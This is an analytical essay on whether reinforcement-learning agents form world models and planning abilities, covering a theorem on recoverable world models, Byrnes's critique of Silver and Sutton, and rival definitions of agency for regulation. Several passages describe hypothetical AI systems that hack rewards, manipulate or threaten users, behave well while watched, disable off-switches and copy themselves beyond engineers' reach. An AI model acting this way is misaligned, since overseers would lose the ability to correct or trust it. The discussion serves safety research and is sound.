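The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ = 0.1, it achieves every goal at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

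Someone who knows only which action the agent chooses for each goal can then calculate an estimate of P, written P̂, whose error is limited:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose pulling a lever opens a door half the time, so P = 0.5. For an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. With n = 501, it is at most 0.033. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one also has an error of at most about 0.105 if it can handle goals of 451 steps.

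The proof works by offering the agent bets. The agent can press a red button to bet that the door will open at most k times in 25 pulls of the lever, or a blue button to bet that it will open more than k times. A competent agent bets on the more likely result. If the door opens 80% of the time, the best choice is blue for every k up to 19 and red from 20 onwards, and this switch puts the probability at about 20/25. Each pull uses two steps of the goal and the button uses one, so 25 pulls correspond to n = 51. An agent with no information about the door would need extraordinary luck to choose well in all these bets, and the theorem requires an agent to choose well for every transition in the environment.

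Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A second theorem shows that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can make the best choice every time even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, so it need not have learned a model. An agent needs a model only when its goals take several steps, as they do in Silver and Sutton's proposal, where agents pursue goals over months or years.

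### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that a competent agent's policy contains the information in a world model but, as Richens and colleagues point out, not that the agent plans with that information. An agent could in principle have stored good choices for a huge range of goals instead, as the chess networks store the results of searches. Researchers would still have to look inside the agent to find out whether it plans, as they did with the Sokoban agent.

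The model also covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. If AdA met the theorem's conditions in XLand, it would have a model of XLand's objects and rules, but the theorem would not imply that it had a model of anything outside XLand, such as DeepMind's offices.

Even a very capable agent's model can omit rare events. Suppose an operator has a 1% chance of pausing a robot whenever it enters a certain room. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error in the estimated probability can be as large as 0.021, about twice the true value, so the agent might make the same choices if the operator never intervened. Limiting the error to a tenth of the true probability would require an agent that can handle goals of about 22,000 steps.

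The theorem does not cover permanent shutdown. The proof assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, because it has to return to the same situation repeatedly to settle its bets. An agent that has been switched off for good cannot return to any earlier state. The theorem could still apply to a robot that its operators regularly stop and restart, since temporary pauses are compatible with the assumption.

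*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two other assumptions: that the agent never chooses at random, and that it sees the complete state of its environment. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half and gives a looser limit on the error. For agents that don't, another result needs only goals with two alternatives. The results still require that every state can be reached from every other, so they don't cover permanent shutdown either.

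The result for agents with a partial view relies on goals that refer to the true state of the environment, including parts the agent can't see. If the door is out of sight, the agent must know how often it opens in order to bet well, even though it will never find out whether it won. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be a perfect agent without knowing the hidden parts of the world. Most real learners are closer to this second case. For example, a health agent whose rewards depend on a wearable tracker doesn't need to know about an engineer whom none of its inputs reveal.

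In both papers, the agent is a rule that receives states and returns actions, and the environment is everything it acts on. Like AIXI, the agent could have a perfect model of that environment without representing its own computation as part of it, and changing its goals would not fill this gap.

### Learning about the world from text

A language model gets its knowledge of the world more easily. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that internet text contains many descriptions of events, actions and their consequences. Knowing what happens to servers without power helps a model predict the next word of a story in which someone cuts the power to a server. The event never has to happen to the model or affect any reward, so two of the conditions that kept shutdown out of MuZero's model don't apply.

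A language model can also read about events that no agent can learn from by experience, such as being permanently shut down. It can read about AI companies, the price of computing power and how engineers test models. Carlsmith observed in 2021 that training on internet text is poorly suited to keeping a system ignorant of its situation. Designers could give a game-playing agent a narrow world just by leaving things out, but filtering every mention of computers and people from a large text collection would be far harder.

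Silver and Sutton object that a system without real-world feedback becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They say a system trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits. This seriously limits scientific discovery but not strategic awareness. Carlsmith tests for strategic awareness by whether a system can answer questions about computing power and shutdown about as well as a person, and human writing already contains good answers to those.

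The agent also has to use this knowledge when it plans, and learning to predict text doesn't ensure that it will. Reinforcement learning on top of a language model could train it to do so. DeepMind's SIMA 2, which acts in three-dimensional video games, combines the two. Such an agent starts with facts about off switches and companies that no game has to teach it. It may not use them, since few games reward an agent for considering the company that runs it.

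To study what each kind of training contributes, researchers can measure, before and after reinforcement learning, how often a language model recognises that someone is testing it. A rise would not by itself show that the model had learned anything new about tests from experience, because reinforcement learning might have made it more likely to use what it had already read.

The two routes may merge in practice. Sutton told Sequoia that an agent that learns from experience could operate entirely on the internet, for example as the interface on someone's phone. Such an agent would encounter text as part of its experience, and would have a reason to learn to read if reading brought reward.

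### The superlearner and the four questions

A superlearner of the kind Sutton describes would be an agentic planner by design, because it would choose actions by predicting their consequences in a learned model. The other three questions are harder to answer because they depend on what the superlearner experiences.

There is a good case that the superlearner's model would come to include people and their power over it. Most of the rewards that Silver and Sutton list, such as profits, sales, exam results and likes, depend on what people do. Sutton told the Sequoia interviewers that other people's minds matter to us. An agent that had to earn profits for years would do better if it could predict customers, prices and the value of faster computers. If its operators sometimes paused it and it could predict the pauses, they would meet all the conditions under which MuZero's kind of training favours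 representing something. Silver and Sutton count some of this knowledge as a safety benefit, since they want an agent to work around faulty hardware and to recognise when people are unhappy with it.

The big world hypothesis gives a reason for doubt. If every agent can only form a rough model of its surroundings, a health assistant might learn which messages lead its user to sleep longer without ever representing the company that runs it. Its model would have the same kind of limits as Cicero's, which represents people only through the orders they might give.

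Time is another obstacle. AdA needed more than a century's worth of play to master a world of simple shapes. Practice that depends on real people can't run faster than real time, and Silver and Sutton note the same limit for physical experiments. A superlearner would have to learn far more efficiently, pool the experience of many copies, or spend most of its time in simulation, where its designers would again decide what it could learn about.

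Experience alone could therefore produce strategic awareness, most plausibly in an agent whose rewards depend for years on people, money and machines. Learning this way would probably take much longer than learning from text, and it could leave large gaps in the agent's knowledge of events that are rare, hidden or final.

Because of instrumental convergence, an agent with this knowledge would have reasons to use it whichever of the proposed rewards it pursued. The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* adds that the awareness Silver and Sutton consider a benefit could also help an agent notice when people are monitoring it, learn which actions make them intervene, and hide behaviour they would reject.

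### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of such agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will be more like MuZero than like language models. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that their plan for steering these agents would fail.

A measured reward is never quite what the user wants. An agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force its user to exercise and prevent anyone from changing its goal. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could copy itself, earn or steal money around the world, and bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or threaten the user into reporting satisfaction.

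The agent may also come to want something other than its reward. It judges new plans with its learned value function, which can differ from the real reward in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they judge taking it to be a bad plan, even though it would be rewarding. Some even take medicines that block the drug's effect, which is much like an agent editing its own reward.

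Engineers currently deal with such failures by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the training, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to produce impressive and profitable systems, until an agent is good enough at planning in the real world to treat its engineers as an obstacle. It might then behave well while they are watching and copy itself somewhere they can't reach.

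Silver and Sutton's answer to bad rewards is the adjustable network, which people can correct as problems appear. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver describes a system that starts to make too many paperclips, detects people's distress and changes course. Silver doesn't claim to have the answers and says the approach needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that the network only chooses among possible rewards, so it can't help if all of them lead a powerful agent to do dangerous things. Short-term rewards might make the agent safer, but they would prevent the long-term planning that the proposal is meant to achieve.

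In a talk, Sutton asked why people already feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes points out that Sutton himself reasons in detail about such AIs in his own paper.

Training on text may also produce different motives from training on experience. In Byrnes's view, a language model picks up human habits because it learns by imitating what people write. A reinforcement learner that sees someone queue for ice cream learns only that queueing leads to ice cream, so it has no reason to queue when pushing in would work better. If this is right, a text-trained agent would acquire strategic awareness sooner than a superlearner, but would also acquire some human decency. A superlearner would need a reward that produced decency, and nobody knows how to write one. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes stresses that such rewards have to be written in code, which can't simply refer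 to kindness as ordinary language can.

Commenters on Byrnes's post questioned parts of the argument. One suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in ways they didn't intend, before they could build extremely capable systems. Another expected fixes to work in every case that developers test and then fail in extreme ones. A third doubted that reinforcement learning must produce an agent that schemes for reward, since it might instead produce one with various likes and aversions, as it seems to in people. That is close to Turner's point about reward. Byrnes answered that it makes little difference whether an agent is ruthless because it is thinking about reward or because ruthlessness has come to seem right to it.

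The objection is convincing about the reward plan, because the plan offers no protection against an agent that would rather not be corrected. But the most alarming part of the objection applies only to agents with strategic awareness. A health assistant could discover the paint-shaker trick by trial and error, but it can't plan around engineers who aren't in its model.

Continual learning would catch many of the other mistakes. Byrnes accepts that an agent that never stops learning gets feedback on each new thing it does, so unfamiliar situations soon become familiar. The exceptions are situations the agent deliberately avoids and actions it can't undo. For example, the engineers' correction would come too late if the agent had already copied itself beyond their reach.

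## How rival definitions classify these systems

A superlearner could plan around its engineers only if its model came to include them. Of the systems in the table below, only the superlearner and AIXI might have such a model, and nobody has built either. In the table, "shown" means code, mathematics or an experiment settles the answer. "Inferred" means the answer follows from what the system observes and what its training or design favours, but nobody has confirmed it directly. "Power" means power over people and the real world.

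| System | Does it plan? | What does its model cover? | Does the model include itself and its operators? | Does power enter its plans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Yes (shown) | Any world a program could generate (shown) | Its operators and its body, but not its own computation (shown) | Yes, when power raises predicted reward (inferred) |
| AlphaZero | Yes (shown) | One board game (shown) | Itself as a player only (shown) | No (shown) |
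| MuZero | Yes (shown) | Whatever helps predict reward, value and its own search in a game (inferred) | Itself as a player only (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Leela's chess network | Weakly, in short forcing lines (shown) | Chess (shown) | Itself as the side to move (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer | Unknown | Chess (shown) | Itself as the side to move (inferred) | No (inferred) |
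| Sokoban agent | Yes, on boards of the usual size (shown) | Walls, boxes, targets and pushes (shown) | Itself as the box-pusher only (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| AlphaStar | Unknown | StarCraft units, maps and strategies (inferred) | Its own units only (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Pluribus | Yes, after the first betting round (shown) | Poker (shown) | Itself as a player whose bets reveal information (shown) | No (shown) |
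| Cicero | Yes (shown) | Diplomacy and the orders people are likely to give (shown) | Itself and the other players, but not its operators (shown) | Only influence over players' orders (shown) |
| Hide-and-seek agents | Unknown | Objects, spaces and other players (inferred) | Their own bodies only (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| XLand agent | Weakly, by comparing ways to meet its goal (shown) | Objects and simple goals (shown) | Its own body only (inferred) | No (inferred) |
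| AdA | Unknown | Objects, and new rules it can learn within minutes (shown) | Its own body and remaining time (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Superlearner | Yes, by design (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first column depends on Carlsmith's loose "close enough" standard for planning. Three other definitions would change some of the answers.

### Search for a represented objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a stricter test. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that earn more reward.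 If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer, the term Taufeeque and colleagues used for the Sokoban agent.

AIXI, AlphaZero, MuZero and Cicero all meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because their equations or code include both a search and a score. Pluribus meets it whenever it searches. Leela's network is classified differently under the two definitions. It counts as a weak planner by Carlsmith's standard and seems to compare a few lines of play, but Jenner doubts that it contains an explicit goal that someone could replace. Carlsmith left out the requirement for an explicit objective partly in response to Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

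The Sokoban agent is a borderline case. It represents several possible routes and chooses among them based on how strongly the network represents each one, and it can choose a longer route over a shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues treat this as pursuing a goal, while a stricter reader could object that no part of the network scores the outcomes. The definition is not precise enough to decide between these readings, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that no general and precise definition of an optimizer existed.

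They also thought that a simple reinforcement learner would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well without a search program. The chess networks count somewhat against this, since they play very well and the evidence for look-ahead covers only some of Leela's moves. But they don't test it cleanly, because both learned from the results of other programs' searches.

A second prediction concerns agents trained in many different situations. Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. It spends f(x) bits on building a network that can do x bits of search for itself, and divides the rest among ready-made habits for the N situations. The total for each situation is:

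(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x, training can build at most 100 bits of search. With five situations, habits alone provide 200 bits per situation, so search isn't worth building. With 100 situations, habits provide only 10 bits per situation, while search still provides 100.

This would suggest that AdA, with its pool of 25 billion tasks, is more likely than AlphaStar to have learned to search. However, Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and the model assumes that a habit learned in one situation is useless in the others. AdA's tasks share the same few shapes, colours and relations, so many habits should carry over from one task to another.

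### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. A mouse that tries to go right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that tries to go left finds it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will go left.

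The same method can distinguish goals from means. If the mouse's position stops affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will no longer adapt to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

A thermostat fails the test for agency because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, concluding that a trained policy with fixed weights is generally not an agent but the training process is.

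On this view, AlphaStar and the hide-and-seek agents generally stop being agents when training ends, whether or not they plan. The Sokoban agent does too, even though it plans. It reroutes when a new wall appears, but its policy already covers boards with different walls. If boxes began to slide two squares at a time, it could not learn this without further training. MuZero would likewise keep searching with its old model if the rules of its game changed.

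If a definition requires a system to adapt when the rules of a game change, whether AlphaZero meets it depends on how the change is made. If programmers edit the rules in its search program, its moves will change at once, though the network's value estimates will still be based on the old game. If they change the game but not the search program, AlphaZero will keep choosing moves as before.

AdA's classification improves the most under this definition. It qualifies because it learns hidden rules over several attempts and changes its behaviour to suit them while its weights stay fixed, although nobody knows whether it plans. AIXI and the superlearner also qualify, because they never stop learning.

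If we include the training process, every trained system in the table meets the definition. The definition then can't distinguish planners from collections of habits, but it can reveal a danger that a test for strategic awareness would miss. A simple learner in the off-switch gridworld may press the button out of habit, without any model of what an interruption is. If the button did nothing, training would produce an agent that took the direct route, so the training process is steering towards disabling the switch.

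The classification also depends on how an analyst divides up the system. Many reinforcement learners train a policy alongside a network that estimates reward. In a detailed diagram of such a system, Kenton and colleagues find two agents, one trying to follow the estimates and the other trying to make them accurate. In a simpler diagram, they find only one. They warn that an analyst who treats the policy as a mere mechanism could wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world.

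### Long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) wanted a category that regulators could use. Their main concern is reinforcement learners that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. If such an agent aims to maximize a reward that people might withhold, it has a strong incentive to prevent them from intervening. They argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. They propose that developers not be allowed to build sufficiently capable ones, and that governments tightly control the resources needed to do so.

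In an interview with Cohen, the host of a Center for AI Policy podcast read out the definition of a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Cohen called long-horizon reinforcement learners the central example. He added that some such agents would be harmless or even magnificent, but that nobody knows how to make sure of getting one of those.

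The definition, as Cohen's host read it, does not specify how many hours or years make a horizon long. By any ordinary standard, the game-playing agents have short horizons. AlphaZero's goals end with the game, an XLand task lasts two minutes, and AdA's six attempts take at most four minutes. These agents also could not escape human control, so the proposed ban would not cover them. AIXI would meet the definition if its last step were far enough in the future, and so would a superlearner that pursued rewards for years.

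The category is also broader than the theory behind it. According to LawZero's profile *Michael Cohen*, Cohen's results concern advanced algorithms that explicitly plan over the long term with a learned model of the world. But in the interview, he included long-horizon reinforcement learners in the category without requiring a separate world model or search program. A regulator could therefore classify a superlearner from its training objective, without finding plans in its network.

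Cohen's category of long-term planning agents is narrower than Carlsmith's in one respect, because Carlsmith doesn't require long-term goals. Cohen described a design called Boxed Myopic AI, in which an agent works with a person in a sealed room and values only the reward it gets before the door opens. The agent might understand how its actions would affect the entire world but have no reason to care about anything outside the room. It could therefore have all three of Carlsmith's properties without being a long-term planning agent. If the design works as intended, Cohen is right to leave it out. Carlsmith would still have to show that such an agent would seek power.

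### Should a definition ignore architecture?

The best argument for ignoring architecture is that a system can plan without a search program. A definition that covered only programs with explicitly coded search would miss the Sokoban agent, which plans using only its trained weights. Developers could also easily avoid such a definition through amortized planning, by deploying only a network trained on a search program's results, like Ruoss and colleagues' transformer.

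Future agents may routinely move abilities from search into their weights. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) describes agents that work out a plan slowly and then retrain themselves to carry out similar tasks without planning, which frees their slower reasoning for harder problems. A definition based on either search or weights would classify such an agent differently as its abilities moved.

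An architecture-neutral definition is hard to apply. Guez and colleagues described the Sokoban network in 2019, but Bush and colleagues did not present evidence that it meets all three of their conditions for planning until 2025, even though the network is small and plays one simple puzzle. It is still unclear whether AlphaStar plans. Carlsmith accepts that it may not be easy to tell whether a system plans, and he lists unclear concepts in this area among the most likely ways for such arguments to mislead. Calling a system "just a collection of heuristics" doesn't help much, because all complex thinking, including human planning, is made up of simpler steps.

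Behavioural tests, an obvious alternative, may fail for the systems that matter most. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen considered testing agents by tricking them into thinking they had a chance to escape. The trick could work in hundreds of published papers and still fail on the first agent able to recognise it, because that agent would have a reason to behave well until deployment. This is why Cohen, Kolt and colleagues want governance to address systems that nobody can test safely. The problem is less serious for agents like AlphaStar, which have no information about tests or deployment.

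The other common objection is that the definition counts a program that plays noughts and crosses by tree search as an agentic planner. It seems odd to put such a program in the same category as a person planning a career, let alone a machine that might take over the world.

Carlsmith's argument is meant to apply only to systems that combine advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. Planning by itself doesn't make a system dangerous. A noughts-and-crosses program has neither advanced capability nor strategic awareness, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

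This answers the objection, but it makes the classification depend heavily on judging strategic awareness correctly, which is easy for a closed game and much harder for a system trained on text or in the real world. The properties also have to be connected. They were not connected in Cicero, because its planner had no access to whatever information its language model had about money and companies. Developers can build such a connection. Osogami describes agents in which Monte Carlo tree search directs a language model's reasoning, combining the search with the model's knowledge. Carlsmith's definition covers this case because it allows a planner to consist of many parts that don't plan on their own.

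### Where architecture still matters

How easily people can read a system's plans depends heavily on its architecture. Printing AlphaZero's search tree shows which moves it considered and how it rated them. MuZero's tree can also be printed, but its positions are lists of numbers, and Guei and colleagues' reconstructions of them became blurry after several imagined steps. Researchers had to train probes to read the Sokoban agent's plans, and nobody has published a way to read plans in AlphaStar, which may not have any.

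Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system's objective could be easier to control when developers write the search program themselves, because they can specify the objective or train a model to predict the intended reward. When training produces the search instead, developers select the network for its behaviour and cannot be sure that it has learned the right goal.

Architecture also determines whether limiting search would limit planning. A cap on search would have greatly weakened AlphaGo Zero. Imposed after training, it would have had little effect on MuZero in most of the tasks Hamrick and colleagues tested. It would not affect Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, whose training data already contained the results of about 24 years of searching by Stockfish. The Sokoban agent has no search program to cap. Its operators could give it fewer passes per move, but it already gains extra passes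 by pacing back and forth.

Current rules mostly count the computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Osogami argues that such thresholds miss abilities that come from computation at run time, which gave AlphaGo Zero much of its strength. But he doesn't think a cap on run-time computation would work either, because agents can store the results of one search for use in another, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use.

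Many copies can also search in parallel. If each run had a 1% chance of finding a dangerous loophole, 100 independent runs would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of finding it at least once, even if every run stayed within the cap.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, regulators allow sequences of T actions only once they know that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very little risk. This limit works for any architecture and doesn't require anyone to find a plan. But the number of actions is little guide to what they can affect. AlphaStar takes thousands of actions in a ten-minute game without any means of harming anyone, while an agent with access to a power grid might cause harm with only a few.

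Architecture affects what a system does in new situations. A search program can use a corrected rule immediately, whereas a network of stored habits needs more training. That flexibility is useful only if the system's goal also carries over. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might head for the doors or for the red objects, and nothing in its training would show which. If it has learned to seek red objects, better planning will help it reach them faster but won't direct it to the doors.
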